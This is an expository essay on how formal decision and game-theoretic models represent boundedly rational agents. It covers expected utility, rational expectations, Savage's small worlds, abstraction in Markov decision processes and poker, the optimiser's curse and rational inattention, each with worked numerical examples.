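# How formal decision models represent boundedly rational agents, and when the modeller must represent what the agents do not know

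## Decision models, their solutions, and the agents they describe

Decision theory is the study of choice among options whose consequences the chooser may not know for certain. Game theory extends it to several choosers, where each one's outcome also depends on what the others do. Economists, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists use both in much the same way. A modeller writes a simplified mathematical description of a situation, adds a rule for choosing, and works out which choice follows from the rule. The people or firms in the description are its agents.

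Most such rules suit an agent who sees the whole situation as the modeller describes it and calculates without limit or error. Real agents simplify, overlook things, run out of time and hold false beliefs, so they may depart from the solution the modeller worked out. A modeller who expects this has to decide how to represent it. Often a single description, shared by modeller and agents, is enough, but in other cases the modeller needs one description of the situation as the agents see it and another of the situation as it is.

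### The parts of a decision model

Take a grower who must decide whether to harvest today or wait a week. The *acts* are harvesting and waiting. The *states* are the facts that matter and that the grower cannot control, here a storm or no storm. Each act in each state leads to an *outcome*: a light crop, a full crop or a ruined one. A *probability* for each state measures how likely the grower thinks it is, and a *utility* for each outcome measures how much the grower wants it. If o(a, s) is the outcome of act a in state s, the expected utility of the act is

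EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(o(a, s)),

which is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Suppose a light crop has utility 6 (the grower gets it by harvesting now, whatever the weather), a full crop 10 and a ruined crop 0, and the chance of a storm is 0.3. Harvesting is worth 6. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the grower should wait. Above a storm probability of 0.4 the answer flips.

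A model can assign utilities to an agent who has no such quantities in mind. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from conditions on preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* states these conditions as three axioms. First, the agent can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons never run in a circle. Second, if gamble P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. Third, if P is at least as good as Q, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportions does not reverse the ranking. If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, utilities exist such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, whether or not the agent calculates anything.

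A *solution* is what a stated rule selects from a model. For one agent, the usual rule selects the act with the highest expected utility. With several agents, a list of what the players can do and what they want does not determine what they will do. *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) therefore distinguishes the game, which is that description, from the solution, which is a systematic account of the outcomes that may emerge from games of that kind.

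The best-known solution is the Nash equilibrium. It is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ),

where Uᵢ is player i's expected utility and σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time, since a player who favours rock invites the other to favour paper. Players may also hold private information, such as the cards in their hands. A strategy then assigns an act to each thing a player might privately know, and the expected utility averages over all the ways nature might have dealt.

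### A bet on a large number

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a single-agent bet. The agent receives a random odd number, n binary digits long, and must say whether it is prime or composite. The agent wins $2 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for declining to answer.

The textbook treatment makes this problem easy, because whether the number is prime follows from the number itself, the agent has the number, and thinking takes no effort. The solution is to work out the answer and give it, however long the number is, and Halpern and Pass note that this is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-person game. That seems right for a short number. For a long one, most people would sensibly take the dollar, because working out the answer earns only one dollar more than declining and may take effort worth much more than that to them.

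We can distinguish two models and an act in this example. The *modeller's model* is the modeller's description of the situation, used to work out what follows from each act. It contains no uncertainty about anything, including whether the number is prime. The agent chooses using the *agent's model*, in which the number may or may not be prime. The *act performed* is taking the dollar. This is the best choice available in the agent's model, but it is a mistake according to the modeller's model because it forgoes a dollar.

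Suppose, for example, that the number is 1,000 binary digits long (about 300 decimal digits) and the agent has no computer. By the prime number theorem, about 0.29 per cent of odd numbers of that length are prime. An agent who knows only this faces the following choice.

| Act | If composite | If prime | Expected payoff for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "composite" | $2 | −$1,000 | about −$0.90 |
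| Answer "prime" | −$1,000 | $2 | about −$997 |
| Decline | $1 | $1 | $1 |

To prefer an answer to the safe dollar, the agent would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of it. (The case for declining does not hold at every length. Beyond roughly 2,900 binary digits, primes are so scarce that an agent who cares only about average winnings does better to say "composite" without looking. Most people would still not risk $1,000 for the sake of one extra dollar.)

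Standard expected-utility theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the theory much of its modern form, saw that this was a problem for his own postulates. In a 1967 passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

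Subtracting a penalty for computation does not by itself remove the problem. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, take up a version of the bet with different stakes and let the agent choose a computer program to answer for it, with a penalty for the program's running time. If the agent picks the program after seeing the number, the best choice is trivial. For a prime, it is a program that prints "prime" and halts, and for a composite, one that prints "not prime" and halts. Both take almost no time to run, but only somebody who already knows the answer can tell which to pick, so the modeller has built his own knowledge into the agent's choice. Halpern and colleagues repair this by adding states in which the number counts as prime although it is not, or in which a program halts sooner than it really would. The modeller knows that such states are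 mathematically impossible, but includes them because the agent cannot rule them out and assigns them probabilities. An agent who trusts a program two times in three gives a probability of 2/3 to the states in which the program's answer is correct.

### Bounded rationality and four sources of the gap

*Bounded rationality* is choice by an agent whose information, attention, memory or computing power is limited. Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957. Two years earlier, he had proposed replacing the all-seeing rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have in the environments where they live.

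Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, identifies four assumptions in the standard, unbounded model of a rational agent. The agent has a clear view of the problem and knows every available option. It has a complete ranking of those options. It can do any calculation needed to find the best option, and it makes no errors. It makes the same choice when the problem is reworded in a logically equivalent way. Rubinstein remarks that the short formula for "choose the maximum" is misleading, since the operation it stands for may be very complex.

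An agent can fall short of this in several ways, and the prime bet has room for all the main ones. An agent may *simplify*, by treating all numbers of more than fifty digits as hopeless and taking the dollar every time. That saves trouble, but it gives up an easy $2 whenever the number ends in 5. Another agent has no such policy and knows perfectly well that a long number ending in 5 is composite, but skims the page and does not take in the last digit. This is *limited attention*. A third reads every digit and knows a method that would settle the matter, such as dividing by each smaller prime in turn, but *computation is costly* and the method would take longer than a lifetime. (Simon's idea of satisficing, in which the agent stops at the first option that is good enough, is one response to costs like these.)

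Last, an agent may have a *wrong or incomplete picture*. Suppose it tests whether an odd number x is prime by checking whether x divides 2ˣ − 2 exactly, and believes that only primes pass. Every odd prime passes, but so does 341, which is 11 × 31, so an agent that relies on the test will confidently call 341 prime and lose $1,000. A picture can also be incomplete without containing anything false, as when it has not occurred to the agent that a neighbour owns a computer.

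An observer who sees only that the agent took the dollar cannot distinguish these cases, but they need different remedies. A larger prize would persuade the agent who finds computation burdensome to do more of it, and it might get the careless reader to look again. It would not help the agent who trusts the faulty test, because that agent is already sure of the answer.

### Giving the agents the modeller's model

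In most formal work in game theory and economics, the modeller writes down one model of the situation and assumes that the agents have the same model.

In game theory this assumption takes the form of *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The chain is needed because each player has to predict the others. According to the survey article *Philosophy of Game Theory*, a rational agent asks what the others will do given their beliefs about what the agent itself will do. If Ann knows the rules but doubts whether Bob knows them, she cannot work out his move from the rules. If she is sure that he knows them but thinks he doubts whether she does, she still cannot work out his move, because it depends on what he expects her to do. Assuming that the game is common knowledge rules out all such doubts.

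The assumption is so routine that it appears even in models of limited agents. Halpern and Pass deduct utility from players for running a program, but they assume that the deduction for every program is common knowledge, and they deduct nothing for finding out which program is best. They acknowledge this and say it suits players with enough experience to know how all the programs behave. Their players are therefore limited when they run a program, but still omniscient when they choose which one to run.

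Agents can share a model without having all the same information. A poker player cannot see the other hands, but she and her opponents can agree on the deck, the rules and the odds. The model includes what she does not know, and both she and the modeller can assign a probability to each hand she might be facing. A player who believed that the deck had five aces would have a different model.

In economics, the corresponding assumption is *rational expectations*, that the agents' beliefs equal the probabilities implied by the modeller's model. Muth (1961) proposed it in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* because theories of markets needed a formula for what producers expect, and the formulas then in use had little evidence behind them. He suggested that expectations, being informed predictions, are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory.

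His worked case is a market for a crop that nobody can store and that takes one period to grow. Let p be the price and pᵉ the price that producers expected when they planted, both measured as deviations from the normal level. Buyers consume −βp, so they buy less when the price is high. Producers supply γpᵉ + u, where u is a random disturbance such as the weather, zero on average. Setting supply equal to demand gives

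p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β,

and so the price will on average be −(γ/β)pᵉ. With β = 2 and γ = 1, suppose that producers expect a price 10 below normal. They cut production by 10, the crop is scarce, and the price comes out on average 5 *above* normal. Their expectation has defeated itself. Only one expectation agrees with the average result it brings about, and that is pᵉ = 0, the normal price.

Muth's reason for expecting producers to end up there is an argument from profit. If the theory forecast prices much better than the firms did, somebody who knew the theory could make money from it, by holding stocks where the good allows it, by running a firm, or by selling forecasts. Those opportunities disappear once the firms' combined expectation matches the theory. He was careful about how much this claims. It does not mean that entrepreneurs' scratch work looks anything like his equations, that their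 predictions are perfect, or that they all expect the same thing. Individual errors hardly matter to the price as long as they do not all lean the same way. (Economists often defend maximisation in a similar spirit, by holding that people behave "as if" they optimised.)

The evidence Muth considered was also about averages. In studies of business forecasts, the average expectation in an industry was more accurate than naive rules and as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, although firms differed considerably and generally underestimated how much things would change. This is reasonable support for using the assumption to explain a market price, but much weaker support for using it to explain what any one firm does. Simon had argued that theories fail because they assume too much rationality, and Muth replied that "dynamic economic models do not assume enough rationality."

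The idea applies well beyond crops. QuantEcon's textbook chapter *Expectations and Behavior* defines H as the law by which people believe the economy moves, and T(H) as the law by which it actually moves when they act on that belief. The two may differ. A rational expectations equilibrium is a belief for which they are the same, H = T(H). Agents and modeller then hold the same law because the modeller has solved for a belief, not necessarily the only one, that satisfies this equation.

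### What economists gain by it

Thomas Sargent, who with Robert Lucas brought rational expectations into macroeconomics in the 1970s, said in *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2005) that the theory involves a "communism of models": "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model." In such a theory, beliefs are among the results, so the modeller does not specify them separately and has no free parameters to describe them.

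If the modeller may give agents any beliefs, some belief will explain almost any behaviour, and the theory rules out almost nothing. QuantEcon gives this as a main reason why economists embraced the assumption. Rubinstein, who has spent much of his career building models without full rationality, sees the problem too. He raises the possibility that rationality is a minimal constraint on the modeller and hardly a claim about people. Without it, he writes, infinitely many plausible models remain and the choice among them feels arbitrary.

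There is a statistical gain as well. If people's beliefs match the true probabilities, a long enough record of what happened also shows what people believed, and the econometrician need not ask them. And the assumption ties different equations in a model together, which matters most when a government changes its policy. Suppose, following an example in QuantEcon's chapter, that households want to hold money with a purchasing power of w₁ − w₂(pᵉ/p), where pᵉ/p is the factor by which they expect prices to rise. They hold less when they expect money to lose value faster. If the government multiplies the money supply M by μ every period, and households know it and expect prices to rise in step, the price level is

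p = M/(w₁ − μw₂).

The price equation now contains μ, which the government sets. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, a constant money supply (μ = 1) gives a price level of M/2. If the government starts doubling the supply each period (μ = 2), the price level is M. An analyst who had measured the ratio of prices to money as one half while the supply was constant, and assumed that ratio was fixed, would put prices at half their true level under the new policy. This kind of error was the core of Lucas's critique of the older macroeconomics, and Sargent told Evans and Honkapohja that the critique consisted entirely of these "cross-equation restrictions".

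Rational expectations has gaps of its own. The same small model has infinitely many other equilibria, in which prices run away in a speculative bubble that everyone correctly foresees, and rational expectations gives no way to choose among them. The agents also tend to know more than the economist studying them, since they already have the probabilities that the economist is trying to estimate. Critics in the 1970s found it incredible that everyone should hold "God's model". Sargent himself pointed out that a typical rational expectations model leaves no room to discuss differences between people's models, however much those differences matter in a real argument over policy.

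### Whose description is a game?

The discussion so far assumes that a formal model describes the situation as it is, and concerns how much of that description the agents share. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, holds instead that a good game-theoretic model should realistically represent how people perceive social life. It should contain the relevant factors "as perceived by the decision makers", which need not be the physical rules of the world. He regards game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. His later book *Economic Fables* again presents game theory as a set of formal models for analysing patterns of human thought.

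If Rubinstein is right, the textbook treatment of the prime bet analyses the wrong game. The players perceive a long string of digits, a small prize and a frightening penalty, rather than a number they can readily identify as prime or not. Declining is the solution to the game they perceive, so there is no mistake, and no gap between solution and behaviour to explain. This is surely the better description for a modeller who wants to understand why people choose as they do. Muth's profit argument gives no reason to reject it, because nobody can make money out of an agent who declines to factor a 300-digit number.

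But a game written entirely from the player's point of view contains only the consequences the player expects. The agent with the faulty test perceives a game in which 341 is prime and the correct answer, "prime", pays $2. That game explains the agent's answer, but the modeller needs a second description, in which 341 is not prime (it is 11 × 31), to explain why the agent then has to pay $1,000.

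## What simplifying a problem does to its solution

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to handle a decision too complicated to solve. One is to simplify the problem until somebody can compute the best act, and take it. The other is to keep more of the real problem and look for an act that is good enough. Simon had worked on both for businesses, which needed procedures they could run with the data they had and a desk calculator. He thought neither was better in general.

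### An optimum for assumed costs

Herbert Simon's example of simplifying comes from his work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. A factory whose orders rise and fall can keep production steady by holding stock, but holding stock costs money. The best plan is very hard to find because this month's best output depends on what the factory would do in each later month after every possible run of orders. The four researchers made the problem manageable by assuming that all costs were quadratic, meaning that they grow with the square of some quantity.

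A one-month version shows what this does. Let x be this month's production, D the demand and x₀ last month's production, and suppose the cost is

a(x − D)² + b(x − x₀)²,

where a and b set how much it costs to miss demand and to change the rate of production. The x that minimises the average cost is

x = (a·E[D] + b·x₀)/(a + b),

where E[D] is average demand. A manager can work this out by hand. The rule is linear, and the only fact about demand that it uses is the average.

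The rule is also optimal only if costs really are quadratic. Suppose that changing production is free (b = 0) and that demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 units. Under the rule, the factory makes 100 units. But suppose the true cost is $1 for each unit left over and $9 for each unit short. The factory should then make 180 units, at an average cost of $90, compared with $250 for making 100. Simon judged the quadratic rule optimal in the simplified world and, at best, satisfactory in the real one.

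Whether the simplified problem's solution is satisfactory depends on how nearly true the simplifying assumption is. Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions in economics by pointing to the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance and still works. Simon replied that the law works well only where air resistance hardly matters, and that the assumption is not unrealistic in those cases. Similarly, assuming quadratic costs is adequate for a factory that loses about as much from a shortage as from a surplus.

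People simplify their goals as well as their costs. In the 1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two administrators seemed to agree on the programme's purpose, but they argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Under textbook economics, they should have divided it so that the last dollar did equal good in each use, but neither could measure that. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Each could draw up a sensible budget for the playground he had in mind.

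### Small worlds

Savage's version of expected-utility theory starts from a list of states and outcomes, and no real list is complete. In 1954 he called a simplified description of a decision a *small world*. Each state in a small world combines many states of a larger world. Each outcome is an act in the larger world, because its consequences depend on facts the description omits.

The grower in the previous section faced a 0.3 chance of a storm, and harvesting now was worth 6 while waiting was worth 7. But a grower who harvests still has to sell the light crop, and the price depends on what the neighbours bring to market. Suppose that a storm would ruin their crops too, making the light crop worth 10 after a storm and 6 otherwise. Harvesting is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2, which is more than 7, so the grower should harvest. The model could be extended further, for example to include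 what the grower will do with the money, and there is no obvious place to stop.

A small world can also give the wrong probabilities. Savage's theory infers an agent's probabilities from the bets the agent prefers. Suppose the grower has sold the crop in advance at a fixed price, so the original figures of 6, 10 and 0 still hold. An adviser who wants to know how likely the grower thinks a storm is offers bets with prizes in crates of fresh produce, which are worth twice as much after a storm. To the grower, a crate promised if there is a storm is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and a crate promised if there is no storm is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The grower therefore bets as if the probability of a storm were 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. If the adviser puts 0.46 into the original model, the answer is to harvest, because harvesting is better when the probability is above 0.4. But the grower thinks the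 probability is 0.3, and so should wait.

In general, if P(B) is the probability of an event B in the larger world, the probability that shows up in small-world bets is

Q(B) = m(B)·P(B) / Σ m(B′)·P(B′),

where m(B) measures how much a given difference in prizes matters when B happens, and the sum runs over all the events B′ that the small world distinguishes. The two probabilities agree when prizes matter equally whatever happens, as money probably would here.

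The grower's bets are perfectly consistent with one another, so examining them would not reveal the problem. Savage worried that a small world might satisfy every one of his axioms and still yield probabilities that differ from those of the larger world. He thought the danger of being misled this way was remote, but he admitted that he had no practical test for it. The figure of 0.46 is harmless as long as the grower uses it only to choose among bets paid in crates, but it causes problems when somebody uses it for another decision.

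Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses a different part of Savage's caution. Savage wrote that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. He explained, using two proverbs, that you can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large world you can cross some bridges only when you come to them.

Binmore reads this as a claim about where an agent's probabilities come from. An agent in a small world goes through everything she might learn and asks what she would then believe. Her first answers will probably contradict each other, so she adjusts them until they fit, giving more weight to those she trusts more. Her beliefs then look as though she had started with a single set of probabilities and revised it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The starting probabilities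 are therefore a product of her thinking, and Bayes' rule only saves her from remembering all the answers. Savage revised his own answers to some questions about gambles in much the same way, after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they broke his axioms.

Nobody can do this for a world with too many possible surprises, and Binmore objects to economists who treat Bayes' rule as the whole of rational learning in such a world. He exempts game theory because a game is a small world almost by definition. He also points out that the procedure ensures consistency but does not improve accuracy. The grower's bets, for example, were consistent from the start, so an agent checking only for contradictions would find nothing to correct.

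### Replacing one small world with another

An agent who starts with the wrong small world can still end up with the right forecasts. In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey (2013) analyses an agent who forecasts a series of events and has many possible models, but can work with only two at once. In each period the agent forecasts with her current model and picks another at random for comparison. She scores each by multiplying its initial plausibility by the probability it gave to everything observed so far, and keeps the one with the higher score. Laskey proves that if one model in the set is correct, and the agent keeps returning to every model, her forecasts converge on the correct ones, as they would if she could use all the models at once.

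The proof requires her to remember all the past data, since she has to score each new model on the full record. Laskey therefore considers an agent who compares two models only on what happens during a fixed trial period, and this agent's forecasts do not converge. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and the agent compares the correct model with one that puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent. She starts out thinking the models equally plausible and runs a three-day trial. One time in eight, it will rain on all three days, and she will drop the correct model, because that outcome has probability 0.125 under the correct model and 0.729 under the wrong one. In a thirty-day trial she would make this mistake less than one time in a hundred, but she would also have to keep any bad model for a month before replacing it.

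If every model in the set is wrong, the agent who remembers everything settles on the one that assigned the highest average log probability to what happened. That model may still be poor. These results also concern the very long run, and as Laskey says, real forecasters cannot wait until infinity.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when an agent could act on her small world straight away and not regret it as she becomes aware of more possibilities. They compare her with somebody who has the whole picture, and give two conditions that together are enough. One concerns utility. If v is the utility of the part of the outcome she has considered and w the utility of the part she has not, total utility must have the form

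U = v + w + k·v·w = w + (1 + k·w)·v,

where k is a constant and 1 + k·v and 1 + k·w are always positive. What happens in the missing part can then raise or lower the stakes in the part she has considered, but it cannot make a better result there into a worse one. The other condition is that the events she has considered are statistically independent of those she has not, and that her probabilities for the former are the ones the full picture would give. If k is zero, the stakes never change and independence is unnecessary.

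The multiplier 1 + k·w plays the same role as m(B) in the grower's bets. If the missing facts are independent of the known ones, the multiplier has the same average whichever known event occurs, and the small-world probabilities are correct.

A homeowner is deciding whether to insure against a flood that has a one-in-ten chance of costing her $100,000. Her utility for a sum of money c is 1 − exp(−c/100,000), a standard form that meets the condition on utility, with k = −1. She should pay up to about $15,900 for the insurance. She has not considered that she might lose her job, which would cost her another $100,000. If the risk to her job is independent of the flood, the most she should pay is still $15,900, however likely she is to lose the job. But if a flood would also close her employer, the most she should pay is about $33,500. At a price of $20,000, she would then decline insurance that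 she should buy, because her small world leaves out the job.

Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent", and correlated risks like this one are common. They also draw a practical conclusion for an outsider who sees more than the agent does. Where the conditions hold, telling her about the missing possibilities would not change her decision and would only give her more to compute. Where they fail, telling her may help. The agent herself is badly placed to check, since she would have to know whether the things she has not thought of are independent of the things she has. (How beliefs should change when a new possibility does come to mind is a further question.)

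### A limit on the loss

A simplification is often slightly wrong everywhere, and it is then useful to know how much worse it can make the agent's decisions. Computer scientists have worked this out for *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent acts repeatedly. In each period the agent is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and determines the probability of each next state. Suppose the grower decides every day whether to irrigate, and the state is the soil's moisture. An *abstraction* treats different states as the same, for example by rounding the moisture reading to the nearest 5 per cent.

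Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider an agent who solves the smaller problem exactly and applies the solution to the original one. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. Suppose the agent merges two states only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. Then, from any starting state s,

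V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

V*(s) is the value of acting optimally in the original problem, and V(s) is the value of following the simplified solution. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward next period counts relative to the same reward now. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no course of action can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ).

The proof has three steps. Merging distorts the estimated value of any action by at most ε/(1 − γ), because a small error recurs in every later period. An agent comparing two actions may overrate one and underrate the other by this amount, so the chosen action can fall short of the best by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent may make a mistake of this size in every period, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

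With γ = 0.9, no value can exceed 10. Merging states whose values differ by up to ε = 0.01 loses at most 2, and merging only states with identical values loses nothing. At ε = 0.05, the bound on the loss reaches 10, the maximum value, so it is uninformative. A patient agent needs much finer distinctions, because with γ = 0.99 values can reach 100 and the bound is already uninformative at ε = 0.005.

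Using this bound presents a difficulty, because the Q* values come from the solution to the original problem, and the agent simplified to avoid solving it. Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for merging states with similar rewards and similar transition probabilities, which the agent can check directly. But that bound is

2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³,

where N is the number of original states. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, it comes to about 180, when nothing can be worth more than 10. Bounds like these cover the worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller. They do show that a modest simplification can be safe, but for a long-lived problem with many states they offer little reassurance.

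### More detail, worse play

With a single agent, the bound at least tightens as the simplification gets finer. For years, the designers of poker programs assumed the same was true of games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ game states, too many to solve directly at the time, so they grouped similar hands together, computed an equilibrium of the smaller game and played that. As computers improved, they used finer groups.

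*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested the assumption on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card and the players bet, then the dealer turns up a shared card and they bet again. The game is small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could measure each strategy's *exploitability* in thousandths of a small bet per hand. Exploitability is how much more than the game's fair value an opponent who knew the strategy could win against it. In every row below, all the player knows about the shared card is whether it matches the private one.

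| How the player groups private cards | Opponent modelled in full | Opponent modelled with the same groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen, king separate | 55.2 | 359.9 |
| Jack and queen merged | 69.0 | 272.2 |
| Queen and king merged | 126.3 | 440.6 |
| All merged | 219.3 | 755.8 |

The right-hand column shows the results of simplifying both players alike, as designers did in practice. A player who cannot tell a jack from a queen loses up to 272.2 per hand. Letting both players in the model tell all three cards apart raises the maximum loss to 359.9, about a third more. Adding betting options had a similar effect. In a no-limit version where the model allowed only all-in bets, exploitability was 238.0, and adding a pot-sized bet raised it to 373.3.

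A game can have several equilibria, so the solver might have found a bad one. Waugh and colleagues checked this by computing the least exploitable equilibrium for each grouping of the cards. That equilibrium still lost more with the cards separate (357.7) than with the jack and queen merged (272.2).

A small game illustrates the effect. One player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in that cell.

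| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game the row player should choose B eight times in nine, which guarantees an average of 5.33. Suppose the row player's model includes only the opponent's columns a and b. Any strategy that plays B at least five times in eight is then an equilibrium strategy in the model, including the full game's eight in nine, and even the worst of them guarantees 3.75 in the full game. Now add column c to the model. Column c pays the row player more against A than against B, so the row player reduces B to six times in eleven. This works well against b and c, but in the full game the opponent can also play d, which pays the row player nothing against A, so the guarantee drops to 3.27.

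The player in the refined model exploits a limitation that the real opponent does not have. This also explains why the middle column of the poker table is in the expected order. Waugh and colleagues prove that if the model includes everything the opponent can do, adding detail about one's own position never makes the equilibrium strategy more exploitable. A player can therefore safely simplify her own side of the game as long as she does not simplify her opponent's. In large games, however, computers usually could not represent even one player in full.

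The finding concerns the worst case, in which an opponent knows the player's strategy and can compute the perfect reply. In the annual computer poker competitions up to that time, roughly speaking, the program that had solved the largest simplified game won each year. Rival programs apparently did not find its weaknesses. Designers still group hands, but they can measure the result in the full game when that game is small enough. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) does this by computing an exact best response to each simplified strategy.

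Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed, in papers including *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014), that for certain classes of games an equilibrium of the simplified game is an approximate equilibrium of the full one. No player can gain more than a fixed amount by switching strategies, and that amount depends on how much the merged situations differ in their payoffs and probabilities. This is compatible with the Leduc hold'em results, because a finer grouping can lower the limit on the loss while the actual loss increases.

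### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option that looks best in a simplified model can also lead to disappointment when there is no opponent. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine a decision maker comparing three options that are all worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker should expect the option to be worth 0.85 less than estimated, even though no single estimate was biased.

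The bias arises because an option is more likely to be chosen if the error in its estimate is positive, and the more options there are, the larger the chosen option's error tends to be. With ten worthless options, the highest estimate averages about 1.54, and with a hundred it averages about 2.5. The disappointment shrinks when the options truly differ in value, since the best one then tends to be chosen for its value. (Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of their figures for this case but not the pattern.) A simplified model is one source of such errors. If the modeller leaves out an option's main drawback, the option's estimate will be too high, which makes it more likely to be chosen.

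Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the option's value and combine it with what one believed beforehand. If the true values of such options are normally distributed around μ with variance τ², and an estimate has error variance σ², the corrected value is

μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − μ).

The noisier the estimate, the closer the corrected value is to μ. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction does not change their order, so the decision maker makes the same choice but expects less from it. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose that μ = 0 and τ = 1. A project estimated at 2 with an error of standard deviation 2 has an expected value of about 0.4, while one estimated at 1 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 has an expected value of about 0.8. A decision maker who took the estimates at face value would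 pick the first project and get, on average, half of what the second would have brought.

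## Limited attention: which details an agent takes in

An analyst can deliberately simplify a decision before anyone makes it, but people more often simplify by not looking at some of the details. For example, a grower may glance at the sky and never open the forecast. If looking takes effort, it can be sensible to miss some details, and economists have a theory of which ones a sensible agent would miss.

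The economist Christopher Sims set out this theory, *rational inattention*, in a 2003 paper. The agent chooses what to learn, weighing better decisions against the effort of getting information. Sims's agent had a fixed capacity for information. In a common later version, each unit of information lowers the agent's payoff, and the agent can take in more when more is at stake. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such an agent chooses from a list of options.

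### The price of information

Suppose the agent knows the probability p(s) of each state s and gets utility u(a, s) from act a in that state. Before acting, the agent can learn more about the state, in any way and to any precision.

To model the cost of learning, the modeller needs a measure of information. The *entropy* of a belief is the average of −ln p over the possible states, where p is the probability the agent assigns to each state. It is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all states seem equally likely. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which an observation lowers the agent's entropy. If a tossed coin is hidden under a cup, the agent's belief about it has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Looking under the cup lowers the entropy to zero and so provides 0.69 units of information. Matějka and McKay motivate the measure by imagining an agent who pays a fixed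 amount for each yes-or-no question. The cost of an observation is then proportional to its mutual information.

An agent who pays for information never buys two different signals that lead to the same act, because telling them apart would cost something and change nothing. Each act therefore goes with a single signal, and the modeller can describe the whole strategy by P(a|s), the probability of choosing act a in state s. The agent maximises

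Σₛ p(s) Σₐ P(a|s)·u(a, s) − λ·I,

where λ is the price of a unit of information and

I = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ P(a|s)·ln[P(a|s)/P(a)]

is the mutual information between the act and the state. P(a) is the average of P(a|s) over all the states.

Now imagine moving a little probability from one act to another in state s. The payoff changes by the difference in u, and the cost changes by λ times the difference in ln[P(a|s)/P(a)]. At the optimum no such move helps, so u(a, s) − λ·ln[P(a|s)/P(a)] must be the same for every act the agent uses. Rearranging gives

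P(a|s) = P(a)·exp(u(a, s)/λ) / Σ_b P(b)·exp(u(b, s)/λ).

The agent is more likely to choose an act if it pays well in the actual state, and also if it looked promising beforehand, which P(a) captures. When information is expensive, P(a) matters more and the actual payoffs matter less. (If the agent has no reason to favour any option beforehand, P(a) is the same for all of them and drops out. What remains is the multinomial logit, a formula that economists have long fitted to data on consumers' choices.)

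Take an agent who must say which of two equally likely states holds, and who wins 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. By symmetry P(a) is 1/2, and the agent is right with probability

e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1).

This is about 73 per cent at λ = 1 and 88 per cent at λ = 0.5. Doubling the prize has the same effect as halving λ, since only the ratio u/λ matters. At λ = 1 the agent acquires 0.11 units of information and nets 0.62. Certainty would require 0.69 units and net only 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 the agent would net by guessing.

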